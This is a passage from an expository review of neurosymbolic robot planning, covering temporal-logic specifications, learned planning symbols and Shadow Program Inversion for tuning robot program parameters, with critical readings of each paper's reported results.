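In a task graph, the symbols stay outside the policy and hand it one step at a time. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-TL-Action*, instead feed a complete symbolic specification into the network, which generates a whole trajectory at once. They write the specification in signal temporal logic, which can state deadlines and order. A robot that must reach region A within 10 seconds, stay out of B until time *T*, and not enter C before A has the specification

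*F*[0,10] in(A) ∧ *G*[0,*T*] ¬in(B) ∧ (¬in(C) *U* in(A))

*F* means "at some time in this interval", *G* means "always in this interval", *U* means "until", and ∧ means "and".

Software can score how well a trajectory satisfies such a formula. For reaching a round object with centre *o* and radius *r*, the score at robot position *p* is *r*² − ‖*p* − *o*‖². If the radius is 5 centimetres and the robot is 3 centimetres from the centre, the score is 25 − 9 = 16. The score for *F* is the highest value in the interval, and the score for *G* is the lowest. A formula whose parts are joined by "and" gets the lowest of their scores. The trajectory satisfies the formula if the formula's score is positive.

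Earlier systems of this kind included the exact position and size of each object in the formula's graph. Vision-TL-Action removes these numbers, so the network has to find the objects in the images. An additional training objective rewards the network when each part of the formula directs attention to the object it names. When Liu and colleagues swapped two object names in the formula without changing the images, attention tended to shift to the newly named object.

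For a simulated Panda arm, the reported success rate was 67.45 percent, against 59.11 percent for a version that received exact positions. But a task counted as solved if any one of 1,024 generated trajectories satisfied the formula. A single trajectory satisfied it in only 3.39 percent of cases, and in 4.69 percent with exact positions. The scoring software also needs the exact geometry to pick out a good trajectory, although the network was meant to work without it.

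The formula therefore influences the movement without constraining it, and when the network generates only one trajectory, that trajectory almost always violates the formula. Liu and colleagues say that a usable system would also need to learn how to rank the candidates and be able to replan. The formula would be more useful as a filter if a robot could locate objects accurately enough to compute the score itself.

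### Planning when perception is uncertain

The loop depends on correct facts about the scene. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) gives each fact a probability instead of treating it as true or false. With a threshold of 0.7, the planner accepts facts with a higher probability and rejects those below 0.3. If a fact in between matters to the plan, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then estimates the probabilities again.

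In Wu and Yu's simulations, each such action reduced the remaining uncertainty by about 29 percent. An uncertainty of 0.5 would fall to about 0.36 after one look and 0.25 after two, which is below the limit of 0.3. Wu and Yu also derive an upper bound on the number of looks and claim that it rises when the probabilities are less reliable. But their formula adds the error in the probabilities to the uncertainty that the planner will tolerate, so a larger error lowers the bound.

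In a test with five simulated household objects, the robot had to build two stacks. The system succeeded in 88 percent of 50 trials. A classical planner given perfect information about the scene succeeded in 86 percent, so the system seems to have done slightly better despite its uncertain perception.

The difference is one trial in 50, too small to support Wu and Yu's claim that it is statistically significant. They also tested a second planner with perfect information, described in almost the same words, that succeeded in 94 percent of trials. Chance is the most likely explanation for the result. Repeated checking cannot explain it, because their published algorithm executes the whole plan and reports success without checking again. A robot that did keep checking could in principle outperform one that starts with perfect facts, since a block can slip after the plan is made.

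In another comparison, the system scored 30 points higher than a "neural end-to-end" method, which scored 58 percent. That method joined a small image network, ResNet-18, to an older type of sequence model and was trained to predict a list of pick and place actions. It was not a vision-language-action model, so its score is little evidence of how π0.5 or a similar policy would do. The most informative baseline is the same system without the extra looks, which succeeded in 78 percent of trials. Looking again seems to help, though the difference is five trials.

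### What a person can change

All four designs let a person change something without retraining, but each has a learned part that remains opaque.

| System | What a person can change | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | objects, placement relations and wording | how the backbone uses the current step, and how the classifier judges that it is finished |
| Chavan and colleagues | order of steps, conditions, and who does each step | the movement within a step |
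| Liu and colleagues | deadlines, order, and objects to reach or avoid | why a trajectory satisfies or breaks the formula |
| Wu and Yu | goals, operators, and the confidence required | how the network arrives at each probability |

Adding to the vocabulary is harder. A new operation in NS-VLA, such as "wipe", needs a grammar rule, a gripper rule and further training on demonstrations. A new predicate in Wu and Yu's system needs labelled scenes to train the network to recognise it.

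An edit also has an effect only if the learned part responds to it. Someone can type a new object name into an NS-VLA instruction and get a correct plan, but that does not guarantee that the robot will reach for the named object. π0.5, for example, often reached for the familiar object when people asked for another.

The plan may not list everything the robot will do. LIBERO-Plus, another team's collection of altered LIBERO tasks, includes a version of the drawer instruction with the words "make sure its closed". When Zhu and colleagues ran NS-VLA on it, the grammar missed this part and produced only two steps, pick and place. The robot still closed the drawer and completed the task. The backbone always receives the full instruction along with the current step, so it can act on words that the plan omits. This made the robot more reliable here, but it also means that deleting a step from the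 plan may not stop the robot from doing it.

### How layered systems fail

If the robot misreads a predicate, the planner produces a correct plan for the wrong problem. Longer descriptions are more likely to contain an error. If a scene has ten independent facts and the robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. In Wu and Yu's system, the network was right only 48 percent of the time when it reported that one object was on another, and ambiguous reports of this kind caused most of the remaining failures. A closer look helps if the first view was blurred or blocked, but it may not help if the network has learned a systematic error, because the network can give the same wrong answer with just as much confidence up close. The check after a skill also depends on perception, so the same error can cause a bad plan and then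 keep the robot from detecting that the plan failed.

In other cases the facts are right, but the skill misses its stated effect. For example, the operator lists on(small, middle) as an effect, but the skill leaves the block hanging over the edge. Replanning can repair this if the robot detects the error and the planner can find a way forward from the new state. NS-VLA, however, cannot return to an earlier step. If the robot releases the bowl beside the drawer, the gripper rule is satisfied, and the pointer may move on to closing an empty drawer. A skill can also achieve its stated effect but knock over a neighbouring object. PDDL treats everything an operator doesn't list as unchanged, so the software must check all the facts after each step, not just the expected changes.

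Some systems try to prevent such failures before the robot moves. Zhu and colleagues mention VAMOS, a navigation system in which a separate model decides which plans a particular robot can carry out. An equivalent for manipulation would have to predict whether a learned skill will work in a scene where it has not yet been tried.

Failures are hardest to detect when a relevant fact has no symbol. NS-VLA derives its plan from the instruction alone, so if the drawer is shut, the plan contains no step for opening it. A PDDL planner with the predicate open(drawer) would add that step, but it would still plan to put the bowl into an open drawer that was full. If the bowl then crushed something inside, every listed effect could be true and the check would pass. A learned skill might avoid this, because it receives the camera image and may have learned from demonstrations to stop when something is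 in the way. But a technician cannot tell from the plan whether the skill will do so.

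## Symbols learned from the robot's own data

A robot can plan to put a bowl in a full drawer because nobody wrote a predicate for full drawers. Some researchers conclude that robots should derive symbols from their own data, so that the vocabulary fits what their skills can do. This would spare people from having to name everything, and could also correct predicates whose thresholds are wrong. For example, an engineer who writes at(pin, hole) has to decide how close counts as "at", but the right distance depends on the skill the robot uses to search for the hole, and the robot can find that distance by trying.

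### The symbols a planner needs

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, note that a designer has almost always given the robot its symbolic vocabulary. They instead start from the robot's skills and ask which symbols those skills require. In their example, a robot has to fetch a key and open a lock in a small grid, a much larger grid or a real room. If it has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, it can plan in all three settings with the same four facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open.

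In their definitions, a state *s* is everything the robot senses, written as a long list of numbers. A symbol names a test *τ* and the set of states that pass it:

*Z* = {*s* : *τ*(*s*) = true}

The symbol AtTable13, for instance, names the set of states in which the robot is close enough to a particular table. Joining two symbols with "and" gives the overlap of their sets, and applying "not" to a symbol gives every state outside its set. A planner can therefore reason with the symbols alone and reach conclusions that also hold for the sensor readings.

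Every skill *o* has an initiation set *I*(*o*), which contains the states in which it can start. If the robot runs the skill from somewhere in a set *X*, it ends up somewhere in the image Im(*X*, *o*), the set of all possible results. Suppose the robot starts in *Z*₀ and plans to run the skills *o*₁, …, *oₙ*. The states it may be in after step *i* are

*Zᵢ* = Im(*Zᵢ*₋₁, *oᵢ*)

The robot can be certain of completing the plan if and only if *Zᵢ*₋₁ ⊆ *I*(*oᵢ*) at every step, meaning that each skill can start from every state in which the previous one might leave the robot. Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states, so the same test shows whether the plan reaches the goal.

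These symbols are sufficient because a robot that can name every initiation set and compute every image can check any plan made from its skills. They are necessary because the condition is "if and only if", so any other correct check must contain the same information. *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, says that this "eliminates the symbol design problem". That holds for planning with a fixed set of skills, but replacing a skill changes the required sets. The proof also gives no reason to expect that people will recognise the sets. The vocabulary can omit any fact that no skill or stated goal depends on, such as a scratch on a component.

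Images can be arbitrarily complicated, so the theory is practical only for well-behaved skills. Many skills end in the same small set of states wherever they start, and the planner can use this effect set in place of the image. It then only needs to check whether the effect set of one skill lies inside the initiation set of the next. Suppose the approach skill always leaves the pin within 2 millimetres of the hole, and the search skill works from anywhere within 3 millimetres. The planner can then put the search after the approach. If wear increases the error of the approach to 4 millimetres, the sets still overlap and the search will often succeed, but the planner can no longer guarantee it. A hand-written symbol at(pin, hole) with a limit of 5 millimetres would be true both before and after the wear, so a planner using it would miss the change.

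Other skills need some preparation. "Walk through the door you are facing" can end in several rooms, so Konidaris and colleagues split it into one skill per door. Picking up a bottle changes the bottle's position and nothing else in the room, so they record which variables each skill changes. These records translate directly into PDDL, where an operator lists only its changes. When outcomes are uncertain, probability distributions replace the sets, and the planner estimates how likely a plan is to succeed.

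### Learning the sets on a real robot

Konidaris and colleagues tested the theory on a two-armed mobile robot that had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. When the light inside the cupboard was on, it was too bright for the robot to perceive the bottle. An open cupboard door blocked the light's switch. The researchers programmed the skills, such as opening the cooler and turning the switch, but not these constraints.

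The researchers ran the skills 167 times, choosing each one by hand to cover the possible situations. The robot recorded depth images, its position and its joint angles, and software compressed each state to 30 numbers. Classifiers then learned the states in which each skill could start, and density estimates described the states in which it ended. This produced 12 operators that an ordinary planner could use. One learned symbol corresponded to the cupboard door being open, a precondition for reaching for the bottle.

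The robot could learn only from what it had sensed. A closed door hid the bottle, so the researchers added a simple memory that filled in hidden areas from the last image that showed them. The symbols were also specific to that room. *Learning Portable Representations* calls this a major shortcoming, because a robot in a new environment may have to relearn its symbols.

### A code made of binary units

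Ahmetoglu, Seker and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSym*, use a single neural network to find symbols for all of a robot's actions. A simulated arm poked objects from the front, the side and the top, and recorded how far each object moved and how the force at the wrist changed. The network's encoder *f* turns a depth image *o* of the object into a short code of zeros and ones. Its decoder *g* receives only this code and the action *a*, and predicts the effect *e*. Training reduces

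½‖*g*(*f*(*o*), *a*) − *e*‖²

The decoder receives information about the object only through a few binary units, so the network predicts best when those units encode differences that change the outcome. The researchers added units until the prediction error stopped falling significantly. Two units were enough for poking, which gives four possible codes. Over ten training runs, the network assigned objects to these codes as follows.

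| Object | Usual code | Share of objects with this code |
|---|---|---|
| sphere | 0, 0 | 99.9% |
| cube | 0, 1 | 99.9% |
| upright cylinder | 0, 1 | 99.9% |
| cylinder on its side | 1, 0 | 93.0% |
| cup | 1, 1 | 100% |

Cubes and upright cylinders share a code because they respond to poking the same way. A similar network trained to reproduce the depth image instead of the effect gave most spheres and cups the same code, although spheres roll away and cups can hold things.

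The arm then stacked objects in pairs, and the network gained one more unit to describe each pair. When the arm released an object over a cup, this unit came to indicate roughly whether the cup was larger, and so whether the object would drop in or rest on the rim. The earlier codes did not represent size because it had not mattered for poking.

A decision tree turned the codes into planning rules. Each path through the tree lists conditions on the codes and ends with the probability of each effect. Software then rewrites each path as an operator in a probabilistic version of PDDL. On 20 random tower-building problems, the planner found a feasible plan for 95 percent, and the simulated arm carried it out in 70 percent. The arm succeeded in only 32 percent of 25 attempts to nest four objects inside one another. Ahmetoglu and colleagues also had to write some predicates by hand, for example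 to count the objects in a tower, because the robot had never stacked more than two.

The same method failed on a sliding-tile puzzle, in which a program moved images of digits in place of a robot. A single move affects only the empty square and its neighbours, and the codes described little else. The planner brought the empty square to the right place in 88 to 93 percent of tests but did not account for the arrangement of the other tiles, which is the point of the puzzle. Symbols that predict the next effect can therefore omit information that a person's goal or safety depends on. For example, a robot that learned to stack blocks with nobody nearby would have no symbol for a hand resting on the middle place.

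### How many actions to distinguish

DeepSym depends on people to define the actions. *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (Kilic, Kartal et al., July 2026) removes part of this dependence by learning symbols for actions as well as objects. A simulated arm pushed, lifted and moved five kinds of object in random directions, 5,000 times in all. One encoder compresses the object's depth image to three bits, and another compresses the arm's whole movement to five bits. The decoder predicts how the object's position, the force on the wrist and the contact inside the gripper change over time.

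Training has two stages. The network first predicts only force and contact, using some of the action bits, which is enough to separate pushing from lifting. It then uses all the bits and also predicts position, so the codes also distinguish directions. This reduced the average error in predicted position slightly, from 1.77 to 1.70 centimetres. To plan, the software looks up the predicted effect of each action code and searches for a sequence that brings the object to its goal. It can also stop an action partway, and it replans if the object drifts too far from its predicted position.

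The number of action bits determines how finely the robot can plan. With four bits, which allow 16 different actions, the planner placed objects much less accurately than with five or six. As a rough example, if half of the 16 codes were for pushes in eight evenly spaced directions, the nearest direction could be off by 22.5 degrees, and a 20-centimetre push could end almost 8 centimetres from the intended spot. With 32 codes, the largest error would be about 4 centimetres. In practice, the codes must also distinguish lifting heights and grasps, though the planner can partly compensate for the coarse choices by combining actions.

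A larger vocabulary makes planning slower. Four actions can form 65,536 sequences with 16 codes, about a million with 32 and almost 17 million with 64, not counting the points where an action can stop early. Six bits were slightly more accurate than five, but Kilic and colleagues chose five bits, or 32 codes, because the search took less time. They did not base the choice on whether a person could keep track of 32 actions.

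With five bits, the average distance from the goal was 4.5 to 5.8 centimetres, depending on the object. A diffusion policy that received the goal position and a depth image missed by 5.1 to 8.0 centimetres. In a stacking task, the symbolic planner succeeded in 40 to 70 percent of tests and the diffusion policy in 17 to 38 percent. Errors of several centimetres are still far too large for assembling electronics. The system also handles only one object at a time and doesn't yet produce PDDL operators.

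The codes are useful for unfamiliar objects. After three random interactions with a new object, the software gives it the existing code that best predicts what happened. It grouped a ring with the cubes because the ring did not roll freely when pushed. The encoder, which saw only the depth image, had grouped it with the balls. Planning worked better with the code based on behaviour.

### From demonstrations to a planning domain

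Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, learn both the symbols and the skills from demonstrations. A later comparison on the Tower of Hanoi reuses their method, which has five stages:

1. A demonstrator performs a short skill, such as moving one block, and the system stores an image of the scene before and after.
2. A person labels the change, for example "move", and says whether the new scene matches one already stored. Each scene becomes a node in a graph, and each demonstration an arrow between two nodes.
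3. The software merges equivalent nodes. Two nodes are equivalent if every arrow that leaves one has a counterpart with the same label that leaves the other, and both lead to equivalent nodes.
4. A logic solver looks for the simplest set of predicates and operators that would produce a graph of the same shape, and a script translates the result into PDDL.
5. The software trains diffusion policies to carry out each operator.

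The solver uses answer set programming, in which a programmer states conditions and the computer searches for a solution that meets all of them. It works only from which arrows exist in the graph, without access to the images or the meaning of the labels. In the tower puzzle, no arrow leads to a state with a large block on a small one. The solver accounts for these missing arrows with a fixed relation between objects that every move must respect, which turns out to be size. Because the graph can represent any kind of change, the method also works for changes that don't involve position. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the solver found an operator for waiting until food is cooked.

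This reasoning works only if the graph is complete, because a move that nobody demonstrated looks the same as an illegal one. Lorang and colleagues assume the graph is complete, and they cite earlier work in which the solver worked despite missing and incorrect arrows. The merging rule as printed would merge all the arrangements in the tower puzzle into one, because every arrow has the label "move" and every arrangement allows at least two moves. The resulting PDDL domain keeps the arrangements separate, so the software must merge less than the definition permits.

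The operators also make the skills easier to train. When the task is to move block 1 to platform 3, the policy receives the positions of those two objects relative to the gripper and nothing about the other objects. The software divides the movement into reaching for the block, grasping it, reaching for the platform and releasing, and trains a separate policy for each step. Each policy has a simpler task than one that must handle the whole scene, and the same policies work for any block.

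Lorang and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments, four with a robot arm and two with a forklift. In block stacking, it succeeded almost every time after five demonstrations. Loading pallets with the forklift required about 30 demonstrations, because the forklift steers with its rear wheels and is hard to control precisely. The symbolic method reliably solved the three-block Tower of Hanoi, while three neural baselines never succeeded, even with 500 demonstrations of the full task. All of the symbolic method's failures happened because a skill did not have its intended effect.

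The figure of five counts only the demonstrations that train the movements. The complete graph for three blocks has 27 arrangements and 39 moves between them, each possible in both directions, so five recorded moves cannot supply it. Even on the three-block tower, five demonstrations gave only limited performance. Adding a few demonstrations of the placing movement worked better than training from scratch with 30. A hand-coded script produced all the demonstrations, and the simulator supplied every object's position, to which the researchers added noise. The experiments therefore did not test learning from people or from cameras. To carry out a plan, the published algorithm runs the skills in order and relies on a learned end condition for each. It does not compare the scene with the operator's predicates after each step.

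### Finding predicates without labelled transitions

*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) starts from demonstrations of whole tasks, along with each object's type and measurements such as its position. It needs no labels or image matching. The software looks for relations that stay constant for a while. If cups often come to rest at similar positions relative to a tray, these positions form a cluster. The cluster defines a candidate predicate, which is true whenever a cup is within a set distance of the cluster.

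The software then chooses the set of candidates that maximises

(abstract states in the demonstrations) − *α* · (number of operators)

Dividing a demonstration into more abstract states makes each piece shorter and each skill easier to learn. But predicates that are too specific create many operators, each with few examples to learn from. The number *α* sets the balance between these two effects. The software also rejects any vocabulary in which the planner could reach the goal in fewer steps than the demonstrator. For example, if no predicate described a box's lid, the planner would produce a plan that put a block straight into the closed box. Because this plan would be shorter than the demonstration, it would show that a predicate was missing.

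To learn the operators, the software groups all changes with the same effects and keeps the conditions that held before every change in a group. These conditions can include coincidences. If the teapot happened to be on the left in every demonstration of pouring, "teapot on the left" could become a requirement. A person who understood the predicate could delete that requirement.

Keller and colleagues tested the method in simulation on building a bridge from blocks, pouring tea and painting blocks. With 300 demonstrations, it achieved high success rates in each environment, including on tasks with new goals and more objects than in training. A version that replaced the symbolic planner with a neural network did not transfer to new goals or additional objects. Another version, which kept the planner but chose predicates by an older criterion, learned more predicates and operators and did worse.

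Lorang and colleagues' method needs very few demonstrations of each movement, but a person has to label the changes and match the scenes. In Keller and colleagues' method, the software does both, but it needs many more demonstrations, and its predicates describe only measured features of objects.

### Who supplies the names

A symbol can be ideal for planning and still mean nothing to a person. In all five systems, people provided something before learning began, and in four they also named the symbols afterwards.

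| System | What people supplied | Who named the learned symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Konidaris and colleagues | skills, and the choice of which to run | the researchers, from averaged images |
| Ahmetoglu and colleagues | actions, object detection, predicates for counting | the researchers, from the objects in each group |
| Kilic and colleagues | random pushing and lifting movements | nobody: the codes remain strings of bits |
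| Lorang and colleagues | labels for changes, matching of scenes | a person who knows the domain |
| Keller and colleagues | object types and features, demonstrations | the researchers, from overlaid images |

None of these papers reports testing whether other people understood the result. Keller and colleagues judged their symbols interpretable because they could give every predicate a meaningful name. That is encouraging, but they had designed the method and the tasks, and a technician deciding whether a plan is safe would start with much less knowledge.

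A correct vocabulary can be very different from a familiar one, as in the solver's version of the Tower of Hanoi. It has one operator, which moves a block *b* from one support to another if four conditions hold.

| Condition found by the solver | Human interpretation |
|---|---|
| p₁(*b*, *b*) | nothing is on the block |
| p₁(*to*, *to*) | nothing is on the destination |
| p₁(*b*, *from*) | the block is on its present support |
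| p₂(*to*, *b*) | the destination is larger than the block |

These are the same four conditions an engineer would write by hand. But the solver favors solutions with few predicates, so it uses p₁ for both "on" and "clear", representing a block with nothing on it as a block standing on itself. This does not affect planning, but a person who read p₁ as "on" would find two of the four conditions absurd. Once someone has worked out the meaning, the technician can edit this operator in the same ways as the hand-written one.

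The labels that people gave the transitions name the operators, which makes a plan easy to read, but they don't explain the rules that decide which moves are legal. Those rules consist of the solver's own predicates, and Lorang and colleagues state that these have no meaning attached. Their own interpretations of the predicates aren't always convincing. In the kitchen, they give the name "greater" to a fixed relation between an object and whatever it stands on. That name made sense for blocks of different sizes, but it is unclear what it would mean for bread in a pot.

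Images can also suggest a name that is too narrow. Konidaris and colleagues tried their method in a computer game in which a character climbs ladders. The top of the highest ladder was the only open spot at that height, so every example of a possible descent came from there. The classifier learned that the character could descend whenever it was high enough, and almost ignored horizontal position. Someone looking at pictures of the examples would probably name the symbol "at the top of the ladder". The difference was harmless in the game because concrete filled the other positions at that height. If a designer removed some of the concrete, the planner would produce plans to climb down where there was no ladder, and someone relying on the symbol's name would not expect this error.

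Even a good name for a code may no longer fit after the system is retrained. The same code in DeepSym could stand for spheres after one training run and cups after another, and Ahmetoglu and colleagues had to rename the codes before they could average their results. A factory that retrained such a system would have to check every name again, much as it would have to retest the controls used in activation steering.

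How hard a symbol is to check depends on the test that defines it. A code in DeepSym comes from a deep network, so people can only look at examples and guess where the boundary lies. A predicate in Keller and colleagues' system compares a measured position with a cluster and a distance limit. An engineer could plot the region this test covers and see whether a cup near the edge of the tray counts as on the tray, even if the predicate has no good name. Because a skill runs until the predicates in its effects are true, changing the limit would also change when the robot stops.

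Lorang and colleagues suggest that models such as CLIP and GPT could eventually match the scenes and label the skills. This would reduce the work, but a model can produce a plausible label for almost any group of images. To check the labels, researchers could show people the named rules and new scenes, ask which steps the robot can take in each scene, and compare their answers with the robot's own tests. Scenes near the boundary of a symbol would be the most informative, because that is where the ordinary meaning of a name is most likely to differ from the set of scenes the robot learned.

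## Readable programs whose parameters are learned

Whenever a robot relearns its symbols, people have to check the symbols' names again. Engineers can avoid this by writing the program in their own vocabulary and letting the robot learn only the numbers in it.

Choosing values for these parameters takes a lot of work. For example, URScript, Universal Robots' programming language, has a function called servoj that moves an arm along a given path. Three of its six parameters (a duration, a look-ahead time and a gain) jointly determine how smooth and accurate the movement is. According to Alt, their combined effect is so poorly documented that even experienced programmers need several rounds of trial and error to set them. Few people can say what the values should be, even though the program itself is easy to read. Alt's neurosymbolic robot programs, which put his hypothesis into practice, use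 a learning system to find the values.

### A program and its shadow

A neurosymbolic robot program has two versions. The source program is the readable version and runs on the robot. Engineers can write it in most languages that build tasks from skills with parameters. The shadow program runs only on a computer and predicts what the robot will do. Software builds it automatically, with one shadow skill for each skill in the source program and one matching parameter for each parameter.

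The learning method makes the second version necessary. A function is differentiable if one can calculate how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. These rates of change, which together form the gradient, show which way to adjust each input to raise or lower the output. Software can calculate them for a model of a robot, but not for the physical robot.

Each shadow skill that involves contact has two parts. A hand-written motion generator *g* takes the parameters *x* and the starting state *s*, and computes the motion the robot would make if nothing affected it:

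*τ*₀ = *g*(*x*, *s*)

For a spiral search, *τ*₀ is a flat spiral. A neural network *n* then corrects this motion:

*τ* = *n*(*τ*₀, *x*)

The network might predict, for instance, that the pin will drop into the hole after two turns and that the motion will end there. The generator already supplies the spiral, so the network only has to learn how the actual motion differs from it, which takes less data. For movements through free space, Alt often leaves the network out.

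The predicted motion *τ* is a list of states at regular intervals. A state can include the gripper's position, the forces on it, and two extra numbers, one for whether the motion has ended and one for whether the skill is succeeding. To train the network, Alt runs the source program with many different parameters and penalises errors in the predicted states and both extra numbers.

The last predicted state of one skill becomes the starting state of the next, as it would on the robot. The whole shadow program is therefore one differentiable function, so the software can calculate how a small change in the approach would affect the search that follows.

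### From the result back to the parameters

Alt's optimisation method, Shadow Program Inversion, starts with an objective *Φ*, a formula that gives a motion a lower score the better it is. The software then repeats four steps:

1. It predicts the motion from the current parameters.
2. It scores the motion with *Φ*.
3. It calculates the gradient of the score with respect to every parameter.
4. It moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the score.

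With step size *γ*, the last step is

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *xᵢ* − *γ* · ∂*Φ*/∂*xᵢ*

After a set number of rounds, the software copies the parameters into the source program. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so a factory can switch to another objective without retraining. The method is called "inversion" because it works back from a desired result to the parameters. An exact inverse usually does not exist, since different parameters can produce the same motion.

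The objective must also be differentiable, which rules out simply counting how many time steps a motion takes. Alt uses the number *eₖ* that indicates whether the motion has ended by step *k*. It is close to 0 while the robot is moving and close to 1 afterwards. The cycle time is then approximately

*Φ*(time) = Σ (1 − *σ*(100 · (*eₖ* − 0.5)))

The function *σ* turns large negative numbers into 0 and large positive ones into 1. A step with *e* = 0.1 therefore adds 1 to the sum, and a step with *e* = 0.9 adds 0. The failure objective similarly averages the success numbers. Its cost must be one minus the average, because minimising the average itself, as Alt prints it, would reward failure. Other objectives measure path length, contact force or distance from a human demonstration, and an engineer can combine them in a weighted sum.

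### A spiral search in numbers

In a program for inserting a steel cylinder into a valve, the robot moves to a point above the hole, searches for the hole in a spiral and pushes the cylinder in. The first two steps have these main parameters.

| Parameter | Meaning | Does the optimiser change it? |
|---|---|---|
| PointTo | where the approach ends and the spiral begins | yes |
| ExtentsX, ExtentsY | width of the spiral in each direction | yes |
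| PathIncrement | distance between neighbouring turns | yes |
| Vel, Acc | speed and acceleration | yes |
| MinForce, MaxForce | how hard the robot presses on the surface | no |
| MinDepth, MaxDepth | how far the cylinder must drop to count as in the hole | no |

Suppose the spiral is 3 millimetres wide and its turns are 0.25 millimetres apart. A spiral of radius *r* and spacing *d* is about π*r*²/*d* long, which here is 28 millimetres. At 10 millimetres per second, a full search takes 2.8 seconds. A spiral 2 millimetres wide would take 1.3 seconds, but it would miss holes more than about 1 millimetre from the centre.

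Suppose the holes tend to lie to the right of the starting point. The program doesn't contain this fact, but the network has learned from earlier searches to predict a shorter search when the start is further right. If moving the start to the right shortens the predicted search by 2 seconds per millimetre, the slope is −2. With a step size of 0.05, the optimiser moves PointTo by −0.05 · (−2), or 0.1 millimetres to the right. As the start gets closer to the middle of the hole positions, the slope flattens and the updates shrink. A smaller spiral can then find the same holes, so the optimiser can also reduce ExtentsX.

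An engineer who opens the program afterwards finds the same three steps with new numbers in the same fields. She can overwrite any of the numbers, and the force limits are the ones she set.

### Speed against reliability

In one experiment, Alt tested the method on a spiral search for placing electronic components on a circuit board. He trained the shadow program on 50,000 simulated runs and 2,500 real ones. To imitate inaccurate positioning, he shifted the robot's starting position at random before each real run. For comparison, he ran the program 250 times with values an expert had tuned by hand.

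Compared with the expert's values, optimisation reduced either failures by 79 percent or cycle time by 31 percent, but not both at once. Optimising for time alone made failures four times as common, and optimising for path length alone made them six times as common, because the robot carried out short spirals that missed the hole. Optimising for the sum of the failure and time objectives did not produce a program that was better in both respects. The choice of objective is therefore a safety decision. If an engineer optimises only for speed, nothing in the resulting program's text will show that it fails more often than the old one.

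The valve task required less real data. Alt trained the shadow program on 128,000 simulated runs in 1,000 environments with different patterns of hole positions and fine-tuned it on 128 runs in the target environment. The task's tolerance was about a hundredth of a millimetre. Across six patterns on a real arm, the optimised program failed in 6 percent of runs and took 2.41 seconds on average. With an expert's values, it failed in 40 percent and took 3.07 seconds. A genetic algorithm, which tries parameters on the robot and recombines the best ones, was given 250 runs, but its programs failed in 74 percent of runs.

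The expert was at a disadvantage in this test, having chosen one set of values for all the patterns without tuning it on any data. A fairer benchmark is a hand-written rule that fitted the spiral to the true hole positions, which a factory would not know. That rule failed in 5 percent of runs, so the optimiser came close to what was possible with perfect information.

### When the hole keeps moving

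Positions in a factory also change over time, as parts wear or a new supplier delivers slightly different components. Alt therefore tested a version that keeps learning during production. The robot had to insert a 14-pin socket into a circuit board by touching down at up to 16 points, all of which the optimiser could move. After each run, the software fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained shadow program on the latest 128 runs and optimised the points again.

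The test covered 10 simulated and 6 real sequences in which the hole drifted steadily, wandered at random or occasionally jumped. The table gives the share of searches that failed.

| Search points | Steady drift | Random wandering | Sudden jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed 4 × 4 grid | 67.9% | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| optimised for success only | 45.8% | 60.5% | 47.2% |
| optimised, with a penalty for leaving the grid | 55.6% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
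| optimised, with a penalty for crowding together | 31.8% | 49.4% | 33.9% |

Optimising for success alone can move too many points to places where the hole has recently been, leaving none to find it after a jump. The crowding penalty prevents this and gave the best results in all three conditions. But a person had to think of it, and it applies only to searches that use separate points. Even with the penalty, a third to a half of the searches failed. Alt names a genetic algorithm and a task-specific rule as further baselines, but he compares the method's failure rates only with those of the fixed grid.

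### Contact forces and screw holes

A parameter value in a readable program may differ from the actual result on the workpiece. In one of the contact skills, the robot moves towards a surface until it feels a target force. It starts braking only after its sensor has registered that force, so the force it applies usually exceeds the target. Its speed and acceleration determine by how much. When Alt set the target to 5 newtons and chose the speed and acceleration at random, the peak force ranged from 3 to 10 newtons.

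He then optimised these parameters for five forces from 3 to 7 newtons, with 250 runs for each. He used the same shadow program for all five forces, trained on 50,000 simulated and 500 real contacts. After optimisation, the peak force differed from the desired force by 0.6 newtons on average, 62 percent less than with the random starting values.

The method also worked with two kinds of motion that have no force control, a URScript command and a dynamic movement primitive. In 1,800 contacts with rubber, foam and circuit boards, only the choice of parameters determined the force. The average error was below 0.25 newtons in 9 of the 18 combinations of motion, surface and force. The error was largest on rubber, which responds less regularly than foam, and reached 2.76 newtons when the desired force was 20 newtons.

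These results mean that a technician who wants to limit the force herself cannot do so by fixing the target force alone. If the optimiser can still raise the speed, the robot can hit the workpiece harder. She would also have to include the contact force in the objective or limit the speed.

The final industrial test combined several skills. The robot had to insert a pin into three screw holes on an engine block, a check that reveals badly drilled holes before assembly. A linear axis moved the block a random distance within a 4-millimetre range before each trial. The optimiser adjusted the search and planned collision-free paths between the holes. The shadow program had learned from real data, consisting of 3,200 contacts and 2,600 searches.

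| | Hole found before | Hole found after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole 1 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 2.29 s | 1.39 s |
| Hole 2 | 6 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 1.95 s | 0.77 s |
| Hole 3 | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.97 s | 0.48 s |

Holes 1 and 2 are narrower, and the curved surfaces around them can lead the spiral away from the hole. The optimiser could change the spiral's size and starting point, but it could not replace the spiral with a search that suits a curved surface. The check would be of little use in a factory for these two holes, since the robot would report about half of the good holes as missing. The planned paths avoided collisions, but Alt points out that the planner relies on a fixed 3D model of the scene. The planner cannot guarantee a safe path if the real scene differs too much from the model.

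### What the structure allows

Learning changes the parameters of a neurosymbolic robot program but not its structure. An engineer or another program has to supply the steps, but the engineer can then rely on them staying the same.

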